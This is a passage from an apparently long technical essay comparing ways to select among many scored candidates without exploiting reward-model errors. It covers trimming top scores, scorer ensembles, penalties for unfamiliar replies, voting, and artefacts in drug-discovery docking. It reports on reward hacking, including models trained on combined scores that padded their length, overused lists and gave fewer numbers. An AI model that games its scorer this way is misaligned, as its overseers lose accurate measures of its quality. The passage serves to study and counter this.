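| Discard the top ten of 100 | 0.88 |
| Cut-off at the 95th percentile, 100 candidates | 0.94 |

No other choice of weights would lift the first five rules above 0.69, because under each of them the weight never falls as the score rises. Any such rule is a mixture of quantile sampling rules, each of which samples evenly from all quantiles above its own threshold. Its average quality is therefore a weighted average of theirs and can't exceed the best of them. To do better than 0.69, a rule has to give some higher scores less weight than lower ones, and trimming is the only rule in the table that does.

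This advantage depends on the highest-scoring candidates being very bad. If the top 5% averages 0.8 in quality instead of zero, a random pick from the top 13% averages 0.87, close to the 0.89 from discarding ten of 100 candidates. If the scorer is sound, the same random pick averages 0.93, while discarding ten still gives 0.89. A developer who suspects only a mild defect would therefore lose little by using quantile sampling, and might gain.

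Trimming also depends more on knowing where the bad region begins. The next table keeps the settings that suit the case where the top-scoring 5% of candidates are worthless, but varies the actual percentage.

| Worthless share | Best-of-4 | Random pick from the top 31% | Discard ten of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Top 1% | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Top 5% | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
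| Top 10% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Top 20% | 0.26 | 0.27 | below 0.01 |

When at most 5% of replies are worthless, discarding the ten highest-scoring replies beats both alternatives, even when the scorer is sound. When 20% are worthless, discarding ten almost always returns a worthless reply, while the random pick still returns a useful one about a third of the time.

A system can combine the two ideas by sampling at random from a band below the top. In the original example, a random pick between the 85th and 95th percentiles averages 0.90. But this weakens Taylor's guarantee. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% multiplies hidden harm by at most 10. If it skips the top 2%, all its choices come from the remaining 8%, and the limit rises to 12.5. In the worst case, the harmful outputs lie just below the cut, which helps explain why *Would it help to cut off the top few percent* could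 offer no guarantee for trimming.

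## Does disagreement between scorers work better than a cut-off?

A cut-off discards candidates because their scores are high. With several scorers, a system can instead discard candidates that only some of them rate highly. If the scorers make different mistakes, this removes overrated candidates while keeping good ones that scored just as well.

### Four ways to combine scorers

A group of scorers that rate the same candidates is called an ensemble. Let r_j(y) be the score that scorer j gives to candidate y, and let J be the number of scorers. The simplest rule returns the candidate with the highest average score:

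mean(y) = (r₁(y) + … + r_J(y)) / J

A more cautious rule uses each candidate's lowest score:

min(y) = the smallest of r₁(y), …, r_J(y)

A third rule lowers the average in proportion to the variance of the scores, which is a form of pessimism:

penalised(y) = mean(y) − λ · (average of (r_j(y) − mean(y))²)

A disagreement filter rejects every candidate whose highest and lowest scores differ by more than a limit τ, then returns the remaining candidate with the highest average score. The developer has to choose the value of λ or τ.

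Suppose two more scorers rate the best-scoring answers about the price of the coat. These scores are again invented, and λ is 0.5.

| Candidate | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean | Highest minus lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C (wrong) | 7.8, 8.2, 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| A (right) | 6.1, 5.8, 6.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| B (right) | 4.0, 4.4, 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

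Two scorers overrate C so much that it still has the highest mean. The minimum, the penalised mean and a filter with a limit of 3 all select A instead. If the third scorer had also given C about 8 points, all four rules would have selected C.

The scores must be on a common scale, which ordinary reward model training doesn't guarantee. If the third scorer added ten points to every answer, the ranking by mean would stay the same, but the minimum and the penalised mean would both switch to C. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

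### Scorers that differ only by chance

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the first three rules in the kind of experiment that Gao, Schulman and Hilton designed. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied both the training labels and the measure of true quality. The team trained five scorers with 44 million parameters each, differing only in the random seed, which changed the final layer's starting values and the order of the training data. In a second version, the team reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

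When selecting from 12,500 candidates, the ensembles improved on the average single scorer by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Quality never fell as the number of candidates grew under the minimum or the variance penalty. It did fall under the mean when the labels were noisy, because one scorer's large overestimate can still raise an average. Going from three scorers to four helped noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little.

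The gains of 30% and 75% probably overstate the practical benefit, because they were measured at 12,500 candidates, where a single scorer may be well past its best N.

Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether changing the random seed makes scorers different enough. They pretrained five language models from scratch, varying only the seed, then turned each into a reward model five times, which gave them 25 scorers for each task and model size. The largest scorers for summaries of Reddit posts were all about 71% accurate on ordinary comparisons. But when choosing the best of 16 summaries, two scorers with the same pretraining picked the same winner 57% of the time, compared with 40% for two with different pretraining.

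The experiment also measured how much of a winner's inflated score a second scorer would reproduce. The winner of 64 summaries averaged 2.88 from the scorer that picked it, 2.63 from scorers with the same pretraining, and 2.35 from scorers with different pretraining. Scorers with the same pretraining therefore reproduced more than half of the inflation measured against scorers with different pretraining.

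The next table shows how often the selected reply beat an unselected reply from the same model, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble had five scorers.

| Rule | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Assistant replies, same pretraining | Assistant replies, different pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
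| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

A single scorer averaged 85.3% on summaries with 64 candidates and 77.9% on assistant replies with 32. Ensembles did better, especially when their members had different pretraining, but penalising disagreement did no better than taking the mean. With the smallest scorers, the cautious rules did slightly better on summaries. Coste and colleagues may have seen a larger benefit from caution because they drew up to 12,500 candidates, which gives rare, extreme errors more chances to appear.

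The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the scorers, so it may have made the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. It also rated the ensembles' choices above those of single scorers. Ensembles of scorers with different pretraining showed a clear further gain on summaries but not on assistant replies.

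Some errors remained in every ensemble. Language models trained on the combined scores used lists in about half of their assistant replies, compared with 8% in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the posts. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and gave fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong. Every scorer in each ensemble gave these changes high scores, so disagreement between scorers could not be used to detect them. This is probably because the trained models' text had moved far from the text in the comparisons, and at that distance the scorers' learned preferences all extended in the same direction.

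### Common errors and separate errors

A simple model explains both the gains and the remaining failures. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality q, an error c that all the scorers share, and an error e_j that belongs to scorer j alone:

r_j = q + c + e_j

All the scorers might, for example, overrate long replies (c), while one of them also overrates replies with equations (e_j). If the errors are independent and the separate errors have equal variance, averaging J scorers leaves an error with variance

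Var(c) + Var(e) / J

and the average variance among the scores for one candidate is

Var(e) · (J − 1) / J

These formulas come from *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026). Averaging the scores shrinks the scorers' separate errors but leaves their common error c unchanged. Disagreement between scorers measures only the separate errors, so it is unaffected by c.

Suppose there are 100 candidates, and quality and each scorer's total error follow bell curves with variance 1. The winner's average quality is as follows.

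| Common share of the error variance | One scorer | Five scorers | Unlimited scorers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.77 | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| Half | 1.77 | 1.98 | 2.05 |
| All | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

If a share ρ of the error variance is common to all scorers, averaging J scorers reduces the error variance as much as averaging J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. When half the variance is common, five scorers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of scorers is equivalent to more than two.

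Trimming would lower quality even in the bottom row, where all the scorers make the same mistakes, because expected quality still rises with the score. Shared errors justify trimming only if they also make expected quality fall near the top, for instance because they are heavy-tailed or larger for bad candidates.

Penalising disagreement wouldn't help in this example either. When the scorers' separate errors follow bell curves with the same variance for every candidate, the spread of a candidate's scores is independent of the error in their average, so a wide spread is no evidence that the average is too high. Disagreement becomes useful when scorers make much larger errors on some candidates than on others, as they did on C in the coat example.

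Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal the common error. If a candidate's true quality were one point lower and the common error one point higher, each scorer's score would be unchanged. Measuring the common error requires outside evidence of quality, such as an answer key or human ratings.

A stronger language model is an imperfect substitute, because any noise in its ratings looks like an error shared by all the other scorers. To fix this, Afrin and Shihab use two outside measures whose errors are independent. They subtract each measure from the scores to get two sets of estimated errors, then calculate how the sets vary together. Noise in either outside measure appears in only one set, so it drops out of the result.

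### When an ensemble beats trimming

The earlier example, in which the top 5% is worthless and quality otherwise equals the score quantile, allows a direct comparison. Now add a checker, a second scorer that rates all the good replies accurately but gives a share s of the worthless ones the same inflated score as the main scorer. The system draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest minimum score. Its average quality is very close to

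(1 − 0.05s)^N · (0.95 − (1 − 0.05s)/(N + 1))

The table compares this with discarding the ten candidates that the main scorer rates highest, for N = 100.

| Worthless replies that also fool the checker | Minimum of two scores | Discard ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| All | 0.006 | 0.88 |

Trimming works better than using a checker once the checker misses more than about 1.3% of the worthless replies. A batch of 100 contains five worthless replies on average, and if even one fools both scorers, a worthless reply is selected. Adding a second checker raises average quality from 0.73 to 0.93 if the two independently miss a random 5% of the worthless replies, but it doesn't help if they always miss the same 5%.

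The checker works better than a cut-off when the main scorer is sound. Discarding the ten highest-scoring candidates then lowers average quality by about 0.10, while an accurate checker does not lower it at all. Even a checker that wrongly rejected a random fifth of all good replies would lower average quality only from 0.990 to 0.988, because the system would still have about 80 candidates to choose from. False alarms lower quality substantially only if they fall mainly on the best candidates.

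Combining the minimum score with a cut-off can work better than using either alone. With a checker that misses 20% of the worthless replies, selecting the reply with the highest minimum score gives an average quality of 0.34. If the system first discards the four candidates with the highest minimum scores, the average rises to 0.91. The system can discard four candidates instead of ten because the checker has already removed most of the worthless replies from the top.

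### What newer tests have changed

Ensembles remain the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), and some methods still rely on disagreement to reveal error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, assumes that the scorer's error can't exceed some function of the disagreement among models and human raters. An error they all share can break that assumption, because it can be large even when they agree.

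*Wrong Together* (2026) finds that language models simulating human users share 58% of their error variance. If reward models shared errors to the same extent, five of them would be equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and adding more could not raise that figure above 1.7.

In the same study, disagreement was a good warning sign for contrasts between estimates. In a random pair of one valid and one invalid contrast, the invalid one had the higher disagreement 87% of the time, compared with about 71% for single estimates. This is plausibly because an error that affects both sides of a contrast equally cancels out. The same happens in best-of-N when all the scorers overrate every reply to a prompt by the same amount. The 58% may therefore overstate the problem for selection, where only errors that differ between candidates matter.

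Developers have also begun to combine scorers from different companies. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with language models grading its answers against written criteria. The table shows the trained model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

| Judges used in training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
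| Best of five single judges | 0.339 |
| Mean of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.307 |
| The same mean with a disagreement filter | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini, with a filter and confidence weights | 0.364 |

About 5% of answers had two ratings that differed by more than 30% of the scale. The filter gave each of these answers the average reward of the other answers to the same question, so they didn't affect training. The confidence weights gave a judge more influence when it put most of its probability on one rating. The result supports filtering over plain averaging in training, but doesn't show that the filter would pick better answers for users. GPT-4o mini also graded the benchmark, which may have biased the results towards the version it had helped to train. On GPQA, which has an answer key, the best ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406.

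Judges from different companies can still share a bias. Liu and colleagues trained a model with one judge at a time and report answer lengths for four of the judges. Answers averaged about 1,600 characters before training and between 3,000 and 4,700 afterward, depending on the judge. If the extra length was mostly padding, a filter based on disagreement between these judges would have missed it.

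Research on image generation provides some evidence that scorers with different training can complement each other. In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) combined two reward models that had learned from different human ratings. After other corrections to the scores, the better model had a 78% chance of ranking an image that matched its prompt above one that didn't, and the combination had an 82% chance. Kim and colleagues averaged the two models' scores for one group of prompts and applied a variance penalty for the others, so the overall figure doesn't show which rule helped more.

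### Artefacts in drug discovery

Chemists face a similar problem when they search for molecules that bind to a protein. Docking programs estimate how well each molecule in a virtual library fits the protein, and chemists then make and test a few hundred of the best. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, found that as these libraries grow to billions of molecules, scores keep improving, but there are also more artefacts, which are molecules that score well only because of a flaw in the program.

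Artefacts are rare overall but concentrated among the highest scores. In a search of 1.3 billion molecules for ones that bind a protein called the σ2 receptor, more than 98% of the top 100 had hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. Such artefacts almost disappeared below the top 100,000. To explain why artefacts take up more of the top ranks as libraries grow, Lyu and colleagues suppose that one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact and that all artefacts outscore real binders. A library of a million molecules would then contain ten artefacts, which would fill a tenth of the top 100, while a library of a billion would contain 10,000, enough to fill all of it.

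Their first remedy resembles trimming. Chemists would test 20 molecules from each of five rank ranges, from 1–100 down to 100,001–1,000,000, instead of testing the top 100. In simulations of large libraries, this cut the share of artefacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%. It would sacrifice few hits if, as Lyu and colleagues argue, a broad range of high-ranking molecules have a similar chance of binding. But the loss may differ between proteins. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports that better docking scores still brought higher hit rates for that receptor.

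The other remedy is to rescore the top molecules with a method that is unlikely to have the same flaws. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) reports experiments by Shoichet and collaborators that did this, and the Practical Fragments blog post *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024) gives further details. The researchers rescored molecules with FACTS, which calculates the effect of the surrounding water differently from the docking program. They first looked back at a search of 1.7 billion molecules for inhibitors of AmpC, a bacterial enzyme. When they plotted the two scores against each other, most of the real inhibitors formed a cluster. Of 268 tested molecules outside it, 262 were inactive.

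They then made and tested 128 high-scoring molecules that nobody had tested before.

| Verdict of the second method | Tested | Inhibited AmpC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely artefact | 39 | 0 |
| Plausible | 89 | 51 (57%) |

Without rescoring, the hit rate for all 128 would have been 40%. A slower, more detailed rescoring method caught 37 of the 39 artefacts without rejecting any real inhibitors, but another slow method caught at most 24 and rejected nine real ones. On data from earlier searches for other proteins, FACTS flagged between 7% and 19% of the top-scoring molecules. Practical Fragments reports that in three of those searches the flagged molecules included one potent binder.

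Sindt, Bret and Rognan (2025) report a less favourable result in *On the Difficulty to Rescore Hits from Ultralarge Docking Screens*. They tried eight rescoring methods on tested molecules from ten large searches, and none could reliably separate binders from inactive molecules in every search. The two findings are compatible if rescoring catches gross artefacts but not ordinary errors. Lyu and colleagues also distinguish the two, describing ordinary overestimates as more common and more evenly spread through the ranking.

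Newer methods don't necessarily rank molecules better than docking. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* compared docking with two AI models, Boltz-2 and AlphaFold 3, on 1,293 tested molecules from AmpC searches. Docking ranked an active molecule above an inactive one 76.5% of the time, compared with 68.1% for Boltz-2 and 60.5% for AlphaFold 3. A method that ranks molecules less accurately could still be a useful check on docking if it failed on different molecules, but the study didn't test this.

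No published experiment appears to have compared trimming with a disagreement filter, in drug discovery or with language models. The docking studies come closest, but they tested spreading choices across ranks only in simulations, while they tested rescoring on real molecules. Rescoring also had the advantage of combining two methods that used different physical approximations. Language-model ensembles often lack this advantage, since reward models trained on the same human comparisons are more likely to share errors.

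### The cost of more scorers

An ensemble of J separate models needs J times as many scoring runs as a single scorer, and more memory. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates that storing ten separate 2-billion-parameter reward models takes about 90 gigabytes. It instead uses one shared model with ten small final layers, which takes 9.34 gigabytes and produces all ten scores in one run. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses a similar design and selects by the minimum score across the ensemble.

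But a shared model makes the scorers share more errors. In the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, the scorers' errors overlapped heavily when they shared only their pretraining, and here they share everything except the last layer. A middle option gives each scorer its own small set of adjustments throughout the model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites earlier work in which this prevented reward hacking better than separate final layers did. It also describes averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. The resulting model takes no more compute to run than a single scorer, but leaves no disagreement to measure.

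A system can also save money by using the second scorer only on the top-ranked candidates. The docking researchers rescored between 165,000 and 500,000 top molecules for each protein, out of a library of a billion. A language-model system could rank all its candidates with a cheap scorer, then have an expensive checker examine them from the top down until one passes. In the example with 100 candidates, of which five on average are worthless, a reliable checker would need to examine only about six.

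## Can suspect winners be recognised one by one?

A developer with only one scorer can still learn more about a candidate than its score. The scorer's internal calculations may show that the candidate is unlike the text the scorer normally handles, and the other candidates in the batch may support or contradict the candidate's answer.

### Penalising unfamiliar replies

A reward model converts a reply into lists of numbers, layer by layer, and computes the score from the last layer. Yu and colleagues' method, which they call caution, uses an earlier layer to measure how unusual a reply is.

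1. The language model answers a few thousand practice questions. Nobody has to mark the answers.
2. A second, simpler network learns to predict the numbers in the reward model's tenth layer for each of these answers.
3. For a new candidate, the system compares the network's prediction with the actual numbers. The squared distance between them is the penalty.
4. The system subtracts the penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, from the score, and returns the candidate with the highest result.

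If T(y) is the tenth layer for reply y and P(y) is the prediction, then

cautious score = score − λ · ‖P(y) − T(y)‖²

The network was trained only on typical answers, so its prediction error is low for those and high for unusual ones. Reinforcement learning researchers use the same kind of error as a bonus, called curiosity, to make an agent explore unfamiliar situations. Here the error is a penalty, and calculating it takes about as much computation as scoring the answer.

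A more accurate predictor didn't make better choices. Larger networks roughly halved the prediction error, but with 512 candidates the selected answers were right 78% to 80% of the time, compared with 81% to 82% for the simpler networks. Yu and colleagues suggest that a very good predictor also handles unusual replies well, so its errors no longer distinguish them from ordinary ones. The choice of what to predict mattered more. When the network learned to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's layer, the selected answers were right at most 75% of the time with 512 candidates.

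The paper also proves that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified model. Each reply is a list of features that follow bell curves. The scorer weights the relevant features correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant ones, and the penalty grows with the irrelevant features. As N grows, caution achieves nearly all of the best possible quality, while best-of-N stays at a fixed share of it. If the two groups of features are independent and contribute equally to the score, that share is 71%, but best-of-N still improves as N grows in that case. The theorem therefore supports caution as a way to reduce ordinary scoring error and doesn't depend on the highest-scoring candidates being bad.

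### Results with a small language model

Yu and colleagues tested caution on answers from Llama 3.2 3B, scored by the OASST reward model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, then also applied it to the 500 harder problems in MATH-500 and the varied, difficult reasoning tasks in BigBench-Hard.

| Questions | Selection by | Highest accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
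| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Score (best-of-N) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| | Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| | Score and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Score (best-of-N) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| | Penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| | Score and penalty | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | Score (best-of-N) | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| | Penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| | Score and penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |

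On GSM8K, the penalty prevented nearly all of the decline. The penalty alone did almost as well, so the score added little once the system was choosing familiar-looking answers.

On the other two sets, adding the score made the results worse. On BigBench-Hard, the highest-scoring of 512 candidates was right only 1.7% of the time. The penalty alone gave 22.1% accuracy, and adding the score halved that to 11.0%. For those questions, the developer should have replaced the scorer or stopped using it. The penalty could still help because it uses the reward model's internal features, which can be informative even when the score computed from them is misleading.

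The best weight for the penalty was high on GSM8K too. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues varied the split of the total weight between score and penalty. Accuracy at N = 512 rose from 71.2% with no weight on the penalty to 76.0% with 40% and 81.0% with 80%, then fell slightly to 79.8% with the penalty alone. Any share from 60% upward worked well, so the developer doesn't need to find the exact setting.

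### Unfamiliar, or just badly formatted?

The model was instructed to write its final answer after four hash marks. According to Yu and colleagues, most replies to the easier problems contain the correct answer, but some don't follow this format, and the penalty filters those out. In one of their examples, the highest-scoring of 1,000 replies was long, wrong and lacked the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th place.

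Accuracy figures from elsewhere also suggest that formatting mattered. NVIDIA lists 77.7% on GSM8K for the same language model, above the 71.5% that best-of-512 achieved. LLMBase's *Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B* gives 48.9% on MATH-500, more than three times the highest figure in the table. Different prompts could explain part of these gaps, but many of the replies with low marks may have used the wrong format or hit the length limit, which was 1,024 tokens (word pieces) on MATH-500.

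A simple program that rejected replies without the final line might therefore have produced much of the gain. Yu and colleagues compared caution with the chi-squared rule, soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson, none of which checks the format. Combining caution with any of the three was about as stable as caution alone.

Even without the formatting problem, unfamiliarity is only indirect evidence of a scoring error. A short proof that the model seldom finds may be the best candidate in the batch, and caution would penalise it for being rare. A familiar candidate can also be scored wrongly. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that when language models were trained with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, their replies were closer to the reward model's training data, but an ensemble of reward models was more uncertain about them.

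Caution is also likely to miss flaws that are common in the model's own writing, because the predictor learns from that writing. In Wahi's five-output example, Scorer B overrated a worthless output that the model produced half the time. That output would be entirely familiar to a predictor trained on the model's outputs. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures the distance from typical replies directly, using a reward model's internal features, but this method has the same limitation if the typical replies contain the flaw.

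### Counting answers

When replies end in a definite answer, the system can compare the candidates with each other. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the simplest version, in which the model solves the problem many times and the system returns the most common final answer. This needs no scorer. It assumes that different correct solutions reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. In the coat example, £75 has three votes and the other answers have one each. With 40 solutions per problem, the method raised the accuracy of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

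Voting discards the scores, which may be useful. A system could use them by adding up the scores of the candidates that give each answer. In the coat example, £75 gets 13.3 points and £80 gets 7.8. But reward model scores have no fixed zero. If every score were ten points lower, the totals would be −16.7 and −2.2, and the system would return £80. A rule that uses only the order of the scores avoids this problem.

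### Majority of the Bests

Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) observed in *Majority of the Bests* that the result of best-of-N often depends on luck. On about 175 of 500 mathematics questions, best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being right, so a new batch could easily have given a different answer. Their method combines voting with best-of-N by estimating which answer best-of-N would return most often.

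1. Draw and score N candidates.
2. Pick m of them at random, where m is smaller than N. The same candidate can be picked more than once.
3. Record the answer of the highest-scoring candidate among those picked.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and return the answer recorded most often.

Step 4 doesn't require any actual repetition. The candidate with the k-th lowest score wins if all m picks have rank k or lower and at least one has rank k, which has probability

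(k/N)^m − ((k−1)/N)^m

For the five answers about the coat, with m = 2, this gives the following chances.

| Candidate | Answer | Score | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | £80 | 7.8 | 36% |
| A | £75 | 6.1 | 28% |
| B | £75 | 4.0 | 20% |
| E | £75 | 3.2 | 12% |
| D | £60 | 2.3 | 4% |

C is the most likely single winner, but the three candidates that answered £75 win 60% of the time between them, so the system returns £75. The scores still affect the result. If only the top two candidates had been correct and the other three had all answered £60, a plain vote would have returned £60, but this system would have returned the correct answer by 64% to 36%.

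The subsets must be much smaller than the batch. With m = 5 in this example, C would win 67% of the time and the system would return £80. If m equals N, the top candidate wins at least 63% of the time however large the batch is, so the method reduces to best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues either set m to about √N or automatically choose the size at which the estimated chances change least. Both approaches worked nearly as well as the best m they found.

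They also analyse a true-or-false question with unlimited candidates. A correct reply has quality 1 and a wrong one 0, and the scorer adds an exponentially distributed error. With an average error of 1, their formulas give these accuracies.

| How often the model is right | Plain vote | Best-of-N | Majority of the Bests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 54% | 100% |
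| 60% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Taking a majority turns a small advantage into near-certainty, whether the favoured answer is correct or wrong. When wrong replies are spread over many answers, as in open-ended mathematics, the correct answer can win with much less than half of the subsets.

Using small subsets also means that a bad upper tail does its damage only in larger batches. In the earlier example where wrong answers had more variable scores, best-of-100 was right only 45% of the time. A batch of 100 with m = 10 would usually give the right answer even if all the wrong replies agreed, because best-of-10 is right about 60% of the time. With 10,000 candidates and m = 100, the shared wrong answer would usually win.

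### Thirty comparisons with best-of-N

Rakhsha and colleagues tested all 30 combinations of three language models, two reward models and five sets of questions, with 128 candidates per question. They report consistent improvements over best-of-N in 25 of the 30. Their tables for the automatic choice of m show 23 gains, two exact ties and five losses, all smaller than one percentage point. The next table averages the six combinations for each set of questions.

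| Questions | Best-of-128 | Plain vote | Vote weighted by score | Majority of the Bests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 56.7% | 60.0% | 61.8% | 63.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 62.4% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 66.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 50.9% | 48.7% | 52.8% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K | 84.4% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 85.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.2% | 77.1% | 62.4% | 79.2% |

The gains were largest on the harder mathematics and chemistry questions. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the method made no difference on average. Weighted voting did very badly there with one reward model, scoring 36% for one language model while best-of-128 scored 78%. Negative scores could be the cause, as in the coat example.

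With a newer reward model from Skywork, Majority of the Bests beat best-of-128 in 14 of 15 combinations. Weighted voting did even better in five of them, so the advantage of Majority of the Bests over other forms of voting depends on the scorer.

The method can lose to best-of-N when the model rarely produces the correct answer but the scorer ranks it highest. In a batch of 128 with m = 11, the highest-scoring candidate wins only 8% of subsets. If no other candidate is correct, it will lose to a wrong answer shared by several other high-scoring candidates.

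Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, instead use frequency as a filter. Their rule removes answers that appear too rarely, then returns the highest-scoring of the rest. This works because a scorer with a small average error can't be badly wrong about a common answer. If an answer makes up a share p of the model's output and the scorer's average squared error is ε², the error on that answer is at most ε/√p. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.32 for an answer the model gives 10% of the time. For one it gives 0.1% of the time, the limit is 3.2, which is uninformative if quality lies between 0 and 1. Di and colleagues prove that this rule avoids losing accuracy as N grows, while both voting and best-of-N can fail. But the rule also discards a correct answer if it is too rare.

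### When many candidates make the same mistake

Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote over many answers is almost never right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Voting over 64 answers lowered the chance of a correct result on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger.

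Strong agreement among a model's answers did not guarantee that the most common answer was right either. On the questions where Qwen's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama, it was right 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where its answers agreed least.

Models that reason at length before answering make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes coincide more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. For the larger model on MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 30% without reasoning to 49% with it. Reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which most answers were wrong, by a factor of 2.7 on average, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Weighting votes by various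 measures of the model's confidence didn't significantly beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset.

Asking several models may not remove a mistake they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

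Sometimes no method of selection can help, because the batch doesn't contain the right answer. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition problems to three open reasoning models. A vote over 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the batch contained the correct answer in only 43% of cases. Ma and Zhang then had the same models write eight programs to solve each problem, and replaced the voted answer if at least six agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 results per 100 and made no correct result wrong, whereas eight further rounds of ordinary reasoning rarely changed anything. Running a program provides evidence that another vote doesn't, but it goes beyond selecting from the original batch.

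### Compared with trimming

Suppose a batch has 128 candidates and the five highest-scoring are all wrong. If Majority of the Bests draws subsets of m = 11 candidates, these five win 35% of the subsets. If they give five different answers, none wins more than 8%, and a correct answer that is common among the other candidates wins easily. If all five give the same answer, the correct answer must win more than 55% of the remaining subsets to be selected. Discarding the top five removes these wrong candidates in both cases, but the developer has to know that five is the right number to discard.

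Trimming discards the top five even when they are correct, and the next candidate may be wrong. Majority of the Bests keeps their 35% share, which is enough for the correct answer to win if the wrong answers are scattered.

Caution can also keep a good winner, and it can select candidates that no sensible amount of trimming would return. In another example from Yu and colleagues, a short, correct answer ranked 976th out of 1,000 by score and first after the penalty. But a penalty protects against bad top-scoring candidates only if it catches nearly all of them. In the example with a worthless top 5%, a second scorer had to detect about 99% of the worthless replies to do better than discarding the top ten of 100, and a penalty used as a filter would have to do the same. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Rakhsha and colleagues compared their method with trimming.

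Trimming needs only the order of the scores, so it works on any kind of text. Caution needs access to the scorer's internal layers, which a developer who rents a scorer from another company may not have. Voting needs answers that a program can match, so it doesn't suit writing such as letters of condolence, which have no final answer. Choosing the letter most like the others could also reject the best one.

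## Can one tell in advance whether to trim, and how much?

A developer who wants to trim has to know roughly how many of the highest-scoring candidates are bad. The most direct way to find out is to collect replies whose true quality people or programs can check, and calculate how well each selection rule would have done on them.

### Testing many rules on one set of labels

Suppose a developer has K replies to a prompt, each with a score and a label saying whether it is correct. Imagine a system that draws N of these replies at random, discards the k highest-scoring and returns the next one. It returns the reply with the j-th lowest score if k of its draws come from the K − j replies above that one and the other N − k − 1 come from the j − 1 below. The probability of this is

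C(j − 1, N − k − 1) · C(K − j, k) / C(K, N)

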